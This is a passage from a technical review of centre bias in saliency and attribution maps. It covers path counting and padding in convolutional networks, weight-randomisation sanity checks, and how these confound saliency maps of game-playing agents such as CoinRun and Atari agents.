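Here $x_i$ is the position of one fixation (a moment when the eye rests), $I_i$ is the image, $\hat{p}$ is the model's prediction and $p_{\text{centre}}$ is the baseline. A model that has learned only the centre bias scores about zero.

Correcting for the centre can change how a model is judged. The AUC, a common measure without this correction, is the probability that the map gives a higher value to a place where someone looked than to a random place. The model UNISAL has an AUC of 0.887 on the dataset MIT1003 and 0.865 on CAT2000, so it seems to do almost equally well on both. But its information gain is 1.006 bits per fixation on MIT1003 and only 0.099 on CAT2000, which means that on CAT2000 it predicts fixations only slightly better than the centre alone does.

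Shuffled AUC corrects for centre bias differently, by replacing the random places with places where people looked in other images. Those are also mostly central, so a central blob scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, prove that the best possible map for this measure is the true density of fixations divided by the centre bias, the same division that recovered the object's brightness in the two-pixel example. Jia and Bruce point out that the measure can overcorrect: it can favour maps biased towards the edges of the image, and may penalise correct predictions near the centre. They propose drawing the comparison points from the images whose fixations are distributed most differently from those in the image being scored.

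Other studies test whether adding an object improves a model that already includes the centre. *Vanishing point attracts gaze in free-viewing and visual search tasks* (2015) tests whether people look at the point where receding lines meet, as at the end of a straight road. Because this point is often near the middle of the picture, the study adds it to a model that already includes a central blob, and finds that the predictions improve significantly. It also finds that people look at the vanishing point when it is off-centre. *Reconciling saliency and object center-bias hypotheses in explaining free-viewing fixations* (2015) similarly tests whether people prefer the middle of an object. Visual features such as contrast are also stronger there, so the study tests whether adding the object's middle improves a prediction that already includes those features.

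Much of this applies to saliency maps of agents. Reporting what a central blob would score takes almost no work, and testing whether an object improves on the centre is the same idea as regression on objects and positions. The best practice to copy is looking at off-centre cases separately, where they exist. Gaze researchers can test their predictions against recorded fixations, but nobody has an independent record of what a network relies on, so a high score for an attribution map usually means that it agrees with the researcher's idea of which objects matter.

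The centre-only baseline needs a change before it is used for an agent-centred game. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* notes that image content explains part of the average centre bias, so its model can reduce the baseline's weight to avoid counting that part twice. This adjustment is modest for photographs, because the objects differ from image to image and are sometimes off-centre. In CoinRun, however, the agent is in the middle of all the frames. A baseline made from other frames therefore removes the agent's image together with its location, and a map that highlighted only the agent would score about 0.5 on shuffled AUC even if the network relied entirely on the agent's image. Such a baseline is suitable for measuring saliency on saws and enemies, but measuring it on the agent requires a baseline from frames in which the agent is absent or somewhere else.

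## Centre-heavy maps from untrained convolutional networks

An untrained network has learned nothing about any game, so a bright centre in its saliency map must come from the architecture, the attribution formula or the frame. The architecture brightens the centre because central pixels have more paths to the output than border pixels do.

### Counting the paths

A small example is a row of nine pixels passed through two convolutional layers, each with a filter of width three. The first filter fits over the row in seven places, from pixels 1–3 to pixels 7–9, and produces one number at each. The second filter fits over those seven numbers in five places and again produces one number at each. A path leads from a pixel through one first-layer number to one second-layer number.

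The seven first-layer numbers feed 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 second-layer numbers, respectively. Pixel 1 contributes only to the first of the seven, so it has one path. Pixel 2 contributes to the first two, so it has $1 + 2 = 3$ paths. Pixel 5, in the middle, contributes to three first-layer numbers that each feed three second-layer numbers, so it has 9 paths.

Most networks use zero padding, which surrounds each layer's input with zeros so that the output stays the same size. Both layers then produce nine numbers. The first and last numbers in the first layer each feed two second-layer numbers, and the others each feed three. Pixel 1 now has $2 + 3 = 5$ paths.

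| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, no padding | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Paths, zero padding | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

In a two-dimensional frame the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so a central pixel has 81 paths, while a corner pixel has 1 without padding and 25 with it. In *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues call this imbalance foveation, after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. They find that zero padding greatly reduces the imbalance but does not remove it, and that without padding it grows exponentially with the number of layers. Tsotsos and colleagues had already described the problem in 1995 for layered models of vision.

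### From paths to gradients

If all the weights are 1 and there is no nonlinearity, the gradient of the summed output at a pixel equals the pixel's path count. Random weights are as often negative as positive, so over many random networks the gradient averages to zero at every pixel. Its variance does not. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show for a single output unit that the variance follows the path count. The argument extends to the sum of all the output units, because any two paths from the same pixel differ in at least one weight and so their contributions are uncorrelated:

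$$\mathrm{Var}(g_i) = C^n N_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, $N_i$ its path count, $n$ the number of layers and $C$ the variance of the weights. The typical size of the gradient therefore grows with the square root of the path count. Without padding, the gradient at the middle of the row of nine pixels is typically 3 times as large as the gradient at the end, but with zero padding it is only about 1.3 times as large.

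The centre bias of a random network thus affects the magnitude of the gradients but not their sign. Averaging absolute or squared gradients over many untrained networks would reveal the pattern, while signed gradients would cancel out. A single untrained network gives a noisy version, and Luo and colleagues averaged 20 to 100 runs for their pictures. A null map made from an agent's untrained network should likewise be averaged over several copies with different random weights.

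ReLU units complicate the calculation because each one blocks the paths through it when its input is negative. Under simplifying assumptions, Luo and colleagues find that this only multiplies the variance by a constant. In their experiments with ReLUs, the pattern stayed close to the predicted shape but depended somewhat on the input.

Computing the path counts directly gives a less noisy map. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, set all the weights of a network to 1, sum its last convolutional layer and take the gradient. The resulting map depends only on the architecture and takes one backward pass to compute.

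### Receptive fields and the reach of the border

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the frame that can affect it. In the example above, a second-layer unit has a receptive field of five pixels, with 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to it. With more layers this profile approaches a bell curve, whose standard deviation for $n$ layers of width-$k$ filters is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

With 20 layers of width-3 filters, a unit's receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of influence across it is under 4 pixels. Most of the influence therefore comes from a small region in the middle.

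The bell curve that Luo and colleagues measured peaks in the middle of the frame because they took the gradient of the central output unit, not because of a general bias towards the middle. A unit near the corner has its peak near the corner. If the output adds up units from all over the frame, their bell curves overlap and give a flat total, except where the border cuts some of them off.

Receptive-field growth contributes to the centre bias by spreading this border effect inwards. The more widely a pixel's paths fan out, the further it can be from the border and still lose some of them. For ordinary filters, the formula of Alsallakh and colleagues for the width $E$ of the affected strip reduces to

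$$E = \sum_i (k_i - p_i - s_i)\prod_{j<i} s_j$$

where $k_i$ is the filter width in layer $i$, $p_i$ the padding on each side and $s_i$ the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. A padded width-3 filter with stride 1 adds one pixel. In the table above, two such layers affect two pixels at each end, and without padding they affect four. Each layer that halves the grid doubles the contribution of every later layer.

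For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the formula gives a strip 180 pixels wide at each edge, so no pixel in a photograph 224 pixels wide has the full number of paths. The strip's width does not depend on the size of the image, so it takes up more of a small frame. Suppose an agent's network has four padded width-3 layers at full resolution, four more after halving the grid and four more after halving it again. Then $E = 4 + 8 + 16 = 28$, and in a frame 64 pixels wide only the middle 8 have the full number of paths. The loss of paths is slight over much of the strip and steep only near the edge.

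The brightest region can also be slightly off-centre. When a filter moves two pixels at a time over a grid of even width, it can reach the padding on the left and top but miss the padding on the right and bottom. Alsallakh and colleagues show that the peak of ResNet-50's path counts shifts towards the upper left for an input of 256 by 256 pixels but stays centred for one of 257 by 257.

One can't assume that every untrained agent has a centre-heavy map. The Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues shrink 80 pixels to 5 cells in four steps. A small network could have the same grid sizes, with width-3 filters, a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding in each layer. If one divides the width of the frame into five strips of 16 pixels and counts paths along that dimension, the strips have 81, 81, 81, 81 and 41 paths to the final cells, from left to right. This architecture gives less weight to the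 right and bottom edges, but no particular extra weight to the middle.

Changing the padding directly tests whether a bright centre comes from the border. Circular padding fills the space beyond each edge with values from the opposite edge, so every pixel has the same number of paths. Mirror padding that includes the border pixels also equalises the counts. If an untrained network's map still has a bright centre with either type of padding, the bright centre needs another explanation.

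### How padding gives a network its position

Over several layers, zero padding can also make a unit's value depend on its distance from the border, even though every filter is the same everywhere. Path counting leaves this effect out. On a plain grey frame, all the interior units of a convolutional layer have the same value, but a unit at the border covers some of the padded zeros and has a different one. Each later layer carries the difference further inwards.

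Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, measured how much positional information trained classifiers contain. They froze a network and trained a small read-out, a single layer of width-3 filters without padding, to draw the same pattern for every image from the network's internal values. One pattern was a smooth blob in the middle. With VGG16, the drawn blob had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the target on photographs and 0.84 on a black image. The read-out scored about zero when applied to raw pixels instead.

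Removing the padding from VGG16 reduced the correlation on photographs to 0.36. This drop overstates the role of padding, because a network trained with padding may work badly in other ways without it. In a fairer comparison, Islam and colleagues trained a separate five-layer network for each type of padding. The correlation was 0.59 with zero padding, 0.40 with edge pixels copied outwards and 0.43 with no padding. Zero padding adds information about position, but it isn't the only source. Some may come from the photographs, whose subjects tend to be in the middle.

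In VGG16, position information also increased with depth, from 0.24 in the first group of layers to 0.69 in the fifth. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where a unit's activity can depend most on the unit's position. However, a read-out shows only that the information is present, not that the network's output depends on it.

Training can strengthen the signal. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) describes filters that learn to detect the padded border and pass its location through the network. A trained agent could therefore use distance from the border to find the centre, even if its random starting weights gave the centre no advantage.

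### Random weights and random images

*When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for the bias in saliency maps themselves. Using ablations, which change one design choice at a time, the study traces a centre-focused bias in convolutional image classifiers to components that include zero padding and receptive-field growth.

The bias persists with random weights, so learning cannot be the whole cause. It also persists with random inputs, so it is more than a response to the outlines of centred subjects in photographs.

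The study finds the bias largely absent in multilayer perceptrons and vision transformers. A multilayer perceptron connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer, so all pixels have the same number of paths through the network. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and connects each patch to all the others, so a patch at the edge has as many connections as one in the middle. Path counting predicts this contrast with convolutional networks, which would be hard to explain if the centre bias came only from the attribution formulas.

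To test what training changes, the study introduces a corner-shift benchmark, which moves the object within the image, and a Center-Shift Index, which measures how saliency redistributes when the object moves. Training shifts saliency partly towards the object, while the architecture still dominates the maps of untrained networks. In terms of the shifted crops in the previous section, training strengthens the part of the map that moves with the object but does not remove the part that stays with the frame.

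In a trained classifier, that remaining part may not come only from the architecture. Szabó and Horváth (2021) show that the most commonly studied image datasets contain too many centred objects, and that accuracy drops significantly as an object approaches the border. Training on such images may teach a classifier to weight the centre more than its architecture already does, and this effect could be stronger for an agent trained with a camera centred on it.

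A smaller result in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) is consistent with untrained networks producing centre-heavy maps. The paper tests each map by deleting its highest-ranked pixels and measuring how much the classifier's score falls. Maps from a completely randomised network did slightly better than maps of pure noise, which the paper attributes to the architecture. A preference for the centre could produce this result on photographs with centred subjects, but so could sensitivity to outlines.

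### Blind spots in a trained detector

Architectural bias can survive training and affect what a network does. *Mind the Pad* began with a traffic-light detector that found a small, clearly visible light in one frame of a road scene and missed it in the next, which differed mainly by a small vertical shift.

Alsallakh and colleagues gave the detector an all-zero image, which contains no scene, and averaged each layer's activity into a map. The first layer's map was uniform. The second had a deviation one pixel wide along the border, and in later layers the deviation grew into lines that spread inwards. These lines lowered the detector's score for traffic lights in a horizontal band near the top of the image.

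To confirm the effect, they placed a traffic light at one location after another and recorded the detector's scores. The detector failed exactly in the band. In one real scene, a light inside the band scored 7%, and moving the whole image up or down made it detectable again. Retraining the detector with mirror padding raised its average precision from 49.6% to 57%. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least half.

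The all-zero image in this experiment serves as a null map for a trained network, and the resulting pattern is not a round central blob. Subtracting a drawn blob from this detector's saliency maps would therefore remove the wrong pattern. A saliency map that was dark in the band would describe the detector accurately, as with CLIP's off-centre dog.

*AdaSpot* (2026) gives a more direct example of bias towards the centre. Its model for sports video computes a saliency map from internal activity and then selects a region to process at higher resolution. With zero padding, the maps generally followed the tennis ball but were weaker near the borders, and the model tended not to select regions there even when they contained the ball. Padding with copies of the edge pixels instead removed the problem in all the experiments. In an agent-centred game, the equivalent would be a weak response to a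 saw or coin that has just entered the frame, which would make the middle look more important by comparison.

### Randomising the weights as a check

Researchers usually compare trained and untrained networks to test the attribution method. A map meant to explain what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a standard test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, working layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared each new map with the original.

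Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) attributes this to guided backpropagation partly reconstructing the input image, which makes its maps look meaningful whatever the class.

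Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave intermediate results. After the weights in several groups of layers were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values but fell to zero almost immediately for signed values. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the input dominates the product, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are random.

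Plain gradients can trace outlines even in an untrained network. In a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU at every position and a sum over all positions, the gradient at an interior pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a flat region, the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the resulting map looks like the output of an edge detector.

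In an agent-centred game, an untrained network's map can also be bright at the centre if it responds to edges, because it can highlight the agent's figure without any learning or extra paths. A null map made from game frames includes this effect while one made from random noise does not, so comparing the two would help separate the architecture's centre bias from the visibility of the figure.

A method can pass the check and still have centre bias. The similarity scores compare maps pixel by pixel or in small windows, and two noisy maps can differ greatly in detail while both are brighter in the middle. Signed correlations are especially bad at detecting the bias because a random network's gradients are positive and negative equally often. The finding that gradients pass the check therefore doesn't contradict the finding that random networks have centre-heavy maps. Comparing the share of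 absolute attribution in the middle of the frame would detect bias that these scores can miss.

Interpretability methods that don't depend on image position can also fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, to language models. In many settings, features from random models score similarly to those from trained models. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe such artefacts as abundant and compare them to a brain scan of a dead salmon that showed signs of social emotion under standard statistical analysis. An agent built on a transformer may therefore still need to be compared with an untrained network, even if it lacks the convolutional centre bias.

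### When similar maps are the right answer

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of the check depends on the task. A standard handwritten-digit image shows a digit on an empty background, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. If an untrained network also responds to the digit, its map will be similar, but this does not show a flaw in the method. They suspect the same problem with the ImageNet photographs, which tend to have one centred object that determines the label.

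They describe this as a confound. The task determines both the images the researcher uses and what the trained network learns, so a comparison on a single task cannot isolate the effect of the weights on the map. They propose using tasks for which the correct map should look different from an untrained network's map.

In one experiment, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the altered images. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In a third, they put two photographs side by side in random order, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. An untrained network's saliency map was positive on both photographs, while the trained network's map was positive only on the relevant one. Guided backpropagation and the plain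 gradient passed all these tests.

The objection weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation but doesn't establish that the method is reliable. These experiments show that its maps can depend on the weights when the task makes the difference large. The tasks were simple, and the evidence is mostly example maps. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

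Agent-centred games have the same problem as the digits. The figure at the centre probably matters to the trained agent, and an untrained network's map may highlight its edges too. If the two maps look alike, the trained agent may still rely on the figure, but its map is little evidence of this because an untrained network produces a similar one. Tests with known answers, which a later section covers, are one way to find out whether the agent relies on the figure.

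### The check on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the weight-randomisation check on trained agents that estimate a Q-value for each action in Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite. They compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game, again randomising the layers from the output backwards. They measured the similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation, with and without negating one of them, and kept the higher value so that a change of sign alone would not count as a difference.

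Most methods clearly depended on the learned weights. The main exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, called Noise Sensitivity in this study. Its maps hardly changed when the output layer was randomized. That layer converts the network's internal values into Q-values, so a map that barely depends on it is little help in explaining why the agent preferred one action to another.

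Huber and colleagues modified the method in two ways to find the cause. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made little difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value made the maps depend much more on the network's weights. The researchers suggest that the original score measures a general disturbance of all the outputs.

A short calculation supports this. Let $h$ be the last hidden layer, $W$ the weights of the output layer and $\Delta h$ the change in $h$ caused by blurring a spot. The original score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W \Delta h\rVert^2$. If $W$ is random, with independent weights of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then for an agent with $m$ actions the average score is

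$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, m\, \sigma^2 \lVert \Delta h \rVert^2$$

When the output layer is randomised, the map on average shows only how strongly the blur disturbs the hidden layer, which still has its learned weights at this stage of the test. The trained output layer gives a similar map if it responds to most kinds of disturbance. If the map uses only the chosen action's output, that output changes by $w_a \cdot \Delta h$, where $w_a$ is the action's row of weights and $\Delta h$ is the change in the hidden layer. This product depends on the direction of the disturbance as well as its size, so randomising the row changes the map.

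The other exception was LIME, which divides the frame into segments of similar pixels and estimates an effect for each one. One similarity measure, based on edges, remained high after randomisation. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the segment boundaries, which are the same for every map of a given frame. LIME was sensitive to the weights on the other two measures, so the high edge similarity is probably due more to the measure than to LIME itself.

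Maps that pass the check can still do poorly on a second test. The researchers started from a fully covered frame, uncovered each map's highest-ranked pixels and measured how quickly the agent's output recovered. When they covered the frame with noise and measured the chosen action's advantage over the average, none of the maps in the main comparison beat random ones on Frostbite or Space Invaders. Making the occlusion maps with grey patches instead of black ones raised their average score on Frostbite from 0.31 to 0.66, compared with 0.40 for random maps. The standard deviations were around 1, so scores varied widely between states.

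The Atari study shows that a widely used type of saliency map for agents can be insensitive to learned weights. It does not measure how much of an untrained agent's saliency falls in the middle of the frame, because its similarity scores compare whole maps without recording where the saliency is.

### From classifiers to agents

Most of the evidence on architectural centre bias comes from image classifiers, many of which have different final layers from game-playing networks. ResNet classifiers average each grid in their last convolutional layer over all positions, so the final layer gives every position the same weight. Many agents instead flatten the grids and feed them into a dense layer with separate weights for each cell.

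This difference matters little before training. The dense layer's random weights have the same variance at every location, so the variance of the gradient still follows the path count. An untrained agent should therefore have the bias its convolutional layers produce, whether towards the centre or away from the right and bottom edges. The strength of this bias depends on the number of layers, the strides and the padding, and a researcher can compute it for a particular agent before training.

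Training can strengthen, cancel or reverse that bias. In the row of nine pixels with zero padding, the architecture alone makes the typical gradient in the middle about 1.3 times as large as at the end. A dense layer that learns weights three times as large for the central cells would easily exceed that effect. If it instead learns large weights for a corner with a key display, that corner could become the brightest part of the map. Among the classifier experiments, Adebayo and colleagues' small digit network is closest to this design because it feeds its convolutional features into a dense layer of 1,024 units, but its digits have the same confound as the agent's figure.

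## What maps of trained agents show in ordinary play

Path counting can't predict the weights that a dense layer learns in training, so the only way to study them is in trained agents. Most published saliency maps come from ordinary play. When a game keeps the agent at the centre of the frame, these maps can't show how much of the brightness there comes from the agent's image and how much from the location, but some of the studies include checks that don't depend on the maps.

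### Two fixed places in a CoinRun frame

In 2020, researchers who examined one CoinRun agent in detail gave an early, clear description of the problem. They pointed out that, unlike photographs, CoinRun frames always show the agent in the centre and its velocity at the top left.

The velocity display belongs to the original version of the game, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. An agent has to know how fast it is moving to act well, and a single frame does not show this. Giving the network several frames at once or a memory can help, but the paper reports that agents learned fastest when the game painted two small squares in the upper left corner. The left square is black when the agent moves left at full speed and white when it moves right at full speed. The right square shows vertical speed in the same way. The 2020 network had no memory and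 received one frame at a time, so it depended on these squares to tell how fast it was moving.

A convolutional filter that responds to the velocity squares also passes over the rest of the frame, where other things can produce the same response. The later dense layers can distinguish the two cases by location. The researchers found features of this kind in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. One feature responded strongly to coins, but in the top left corner it responded to a white velocity square, so a single name such as "coin detector" would be wrong there.

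A common way to find out what a feature responds to is to generate an image that excites it as much as possible, but for this network the method gave only featureless clouds of colour. The researchers instead collected a few thousand frames from play and applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which summarises a layer's many channels as a smaller number of patterns. For each pattern, they displayed the patches of real frames that produced the strongest responses, then labelled the pattern by hand. One label was "Agent or enemy moving right", so even the agent's own figure shared a pattern with enemies.

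NMF treats every position in every frame as a separate sample and discards where it came from. To recover this information, the researchers took each position in turn, found the frame with the strongest response there, and displayed the patch from that frame at the same position. The patches form a picture laid out like a game frame. For the coin feature, the left half of the picture is almost empty because coins never appear in the left half of a frame.

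This method reveals features whose meaning changes with location, but it can't isolate the effect of the centre. All the frames come from play, so every candidate for the central position contains the agent. The picture can show which pose or surroundings activate a feature most in the centre, but not how the feature responds to an empty centre or to the agent in a corner.

### Attribution from a hidden layer

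The researchers computed attributions for the hidden layer instead of the pixels. They wrote the value function as $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the layer's activity for frame $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network. They then applied integrated gradients along a straight path from zero activity:

$$a = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

In practice, the researchers averaged the gradient at ten points along the path. The attributions sum to $V(x) - F(0)$, and $F(0)$ was of the same order as the average value, so the baseline corresponds to a fairly ordinary prediction. They describe positive attribution as "good news" about reaching the coin and negative attribution as "bad news".

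A baseline of zero activity avoids the problem that black pixels get no attribution from a black baseline, but the resulting map is less precise about location. Because of the filters and pooling step before this layer, each position in it depends on a window of 24 by 24 pixels. A bright spot in the middle can therefore come from anything within about 12 pixels of the agent, such as the floor or a nearby saw. The architecture also favours the middle slightly. Based on the path counts in the previous section, the typical gradient in an untrained copy would be roughly 1.6 times as large at the layer's centre as at the midpoint of an edge.

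The attributions were highly concentrated. The researchers reduced the layer to four features on a grid of 32 by 32 positions, giving 4,096 pairs of position and feature. In one example frame, the top ten pairs accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. The researchers suggest that the network may recognise objects from small configurations of pixels. Their interface spreads each attribution over nearby positions so that the coloured area reflects its strength, although this loses some spatial precision.

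When a few positions hold much of the attribution, the share that falls in the middle of the frame can depend heavily on where the central region's boundary is drawn. If one position holds 20% of the total and lies just inside the boundary, moving the boundary inward by one position removes those 20 percentage points from the central share. A study that reports a central share should therefore try regions of several sizes.

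Some attributions had an unexpected sign. In the same example frame, the feature for saws had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. The researchers' best guess is collinearity, meaning two things occur together so often that training doesn't determine how the network divides the credit between them. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

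The two networks give the same value whenever the coin and the wall appear together, but their maps differ. A map of absolute values would total 2% for the first network and 4% for the second. The networks would also react differently to a coin without a wall. The next section describes a CoinRun agent that ignores a coin moved away from the end of the level.

The agent and the centre are perfectly collinear in this sense, because the agent always appears at the centre during play, whereas the game could show the coin and the wall separately in some frames. In the earlier example, the agent's image and the location together contributed 11. The split could be 11 and 0, or 13 and −2, so the centre can be bright even if the location's contribution is negative.

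### An agent that looked like a saw

The researchers also searched for moments when the value function was badly wrong. At one point the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one time step, because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85% for one time step, because the network mistook the agent, a grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background, for a saw. The frame also contained a real saw, but the attribution was larger on the agent.

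The second error is some of the best evidence from ordinary play that a signal at the centre of the frame can depend on what is there. The agent was also in the middle of the frame before and after the error, so location alone can't explain the sudden drop. Something in the picture must have changed, most plausibly the agent's pose or the background behind it.

The saw's location may still have affected the size of the drop. A saw in the middle of the frame is touching the agent, so the network could have learned to give saw-like patterns there an especially large negative weight. In the earlier table of four readings, this would be an interaction between object and location.

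There is also reason to be careful with this frame, because the researchers report that most features in it had a lot of both positive and negative attribution, which they could not explain well. In such frames, a significant part of the attribution often fits none of the named features. Redrawing the same frame with the agent standing up would be a more direct test, because one could compare the two values without a map.

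### Checking the features by editing the network

For two of the features, the researchers tested their reading by changing the network's weights. Each feature corresponds to a direction $v$ in the layer's activity. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of the activity that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest. If the feature really detects saws, the edited agent should run into saws more often but otherwise play as before. The researchers ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that the agent failed, by the cause of the failure:

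| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature made failures from saws about 34 times as common and hardly changed other kinds of failure. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased failures from right-moving ones, which is not surprising because enemies can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence than a heatmap because they measure what the agent does.

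The agent could still partly detect saws after the edit. When the game did not draw the saws, they caused the original network to fail 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature raised the failure rate by only about 39% as much as hiding the saws did, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws, which a map of this one feature would miss.

The edits confirm what the features detect but do not test the role of location, because each one removes a feature from the whole frame. The researchers also left the feature shared by the agent and right-moving enemies in place. Setting that feature to zero only at the central positions would be a useful extension. If the agent then played worse, that would show that its play depends on the feature's response there, but not whether the response came from the figure or from something near it.

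### Agents under other cameras

If the camera does not follow the agent, a bright patch around the agent needs an explanation other than the frame's centre. For example, *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* uses the blur method to map an ordinary, attention-free agent in Ms. Pac-Man, which has a fixed view. The published maps come from a single frame after more than 200 frames of play.

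The policy map was brightest around and just in front of the player, which is plausibly a proximity effect. The value map was brightest on the score. The paper makes no claim about the centre of the frame, and one frame can't show that the bright area follows the player.

The score stays in the same place throughout the game, and its digits help predict reward. Brightness there in a saliency map can reflect the digits, the location or both. A fixed view therefore removes the confound for the player but not for everything else on the screen.

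The paper's other agent, which has a built-in attention mechanism, offers a way to compare content with location. The agent sends out several queries, and each query gives every position $(i, j)$ a score with two parts:

$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_h q_h K_{ijh}}_{\text{what}} + \underbrace{\sum_h q'_h S_{ijh}}_{\text{where}}$$

Here $K$ describes what the network has detected at each position, $S$ is a fixed code for that position, and $q$ and $q'$ are the two halves of the query. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The paper colours a position red if the "what" part of its score is larger and blue if the "where" part is.

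In the racing game Enduro, one query follows the player's car and the score mostly by content. Another depends mostly on location and covers the area right in front of the car, which the paper compares to a trip-wire. This area moves with the player because the agent can choose a new location at every time step. A location-based signal therefore need not stay fixed in the frame.

The split is informative, but I would not treat the colours as a measurement of object-driven and centre-driven signals. The description $K$ comes from convolutional layers, which the paper acknowledges may encode some absolute position. The comparison is also flawed, because adding the same amount at every position does not change the output of a softmax. If the "what" part is 5 everywhere, it has no effect on where the agent attends, but it can still turn the whole map red. Subtracting each part's average over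 the frame before comparing them would fix this.

Attention maps and Grad-CAM maps can also appear in slightly the wrong place. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, trace this to the usual practice of stretching a coarse grid over the frame. Suppose a layer without padding moves filters 8 pixels wide across a 64-pixel frame, 4 pixels at a time. It produces 15 cells across, each 4.27 pixels wide once stretched over the frame. The first cell's filter covers pixels centred at 4, but the map draws the cell centred at 2.1. The last cell's centre moves from 60 to 61.9, while the middle cell's stays at 32.

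In an agent-centred view, a stretched map of this kind would therefore place a spot on the agent correctly but shift spots near the edges outwards by up to about 2 pixels. More layers can increase the error. An object can also fall within several overlapping filter windows, so more than one cell may respond to it. This overlap probably explains more of Pham and Cangelosi's examples from the attention agent than stretching does. In Space Invaders, one of the agent's attention maps appears shifted towards the top left of the enemies and another towards the bottom left, whereas stretching alone would shift both maps in the same way.

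Jucys and colleagues also report that, for the first-person Minecraft agent VPT, gradient maps highlight a tree's leaves more than its trunk when the tree is too far away to chop. They do not discuss the centre of the frame or say where in the frame the distant trees were. Their maps passed two sanity checks, one of which randomises the network's weights, but as the previous section explained, maps can pass the randomisation check and still favour the middle of the frame.

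One of their examples does show attribution in places with nothing in them. When VPT opened its inventory, the gradient map highlighted the first slot of the item bar, the off-hand slot and the crafting area, although the agent had no items. An empty slot indicates that the agent still needs wood, so it is useful for the network to give weight to that location whatever it contains. However, each slot also has a visible outline, and the network may be responding to that.

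### Five CoinRun agents and their "focus"

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares five CoinRun agents using Grad-CAM and LRP saliency maps, made at five points between the start of training and step 995,000. DQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action, while PPO, a standard method, trains the policy directly. ICM also receives a curiosity reward when it wrongly predicts what happens next, and the remaining two agents have a reward for novelty.

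Pandev concludes that ICM gradually learned to focus on meaningful regions such as platform edges and collectibles, while DQN's maps remained broad and often misplaced. The paper reports coverage of 37.6% for ICM and 28.1% for DQN, with the other three in between.

These agents played the Procgen version of CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues describe as significantly harder because it no longer paints the velocity onto the frame. According to the documentation of EnvPool, a library that includes the Procgen games, the agent is centred and velocity painting is off by default. Pandev mentions no change to either setting, so the agent was presumably in the middle of every frame.

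Most of the rival explanations could therefore also account for ICM's apparent focus. The agent spends much of its time standing on a platform in the middle of the frame, so a bright patch near a platform edge may come from the agent's image, the edge or the location in the frame. The study did not move or remove any objects. It included maps made at step 0, before any training, but did not use them as null maps. Comparing the later maps with these would have taken almost no extra work and would have shown how much of the pattern was present before training.

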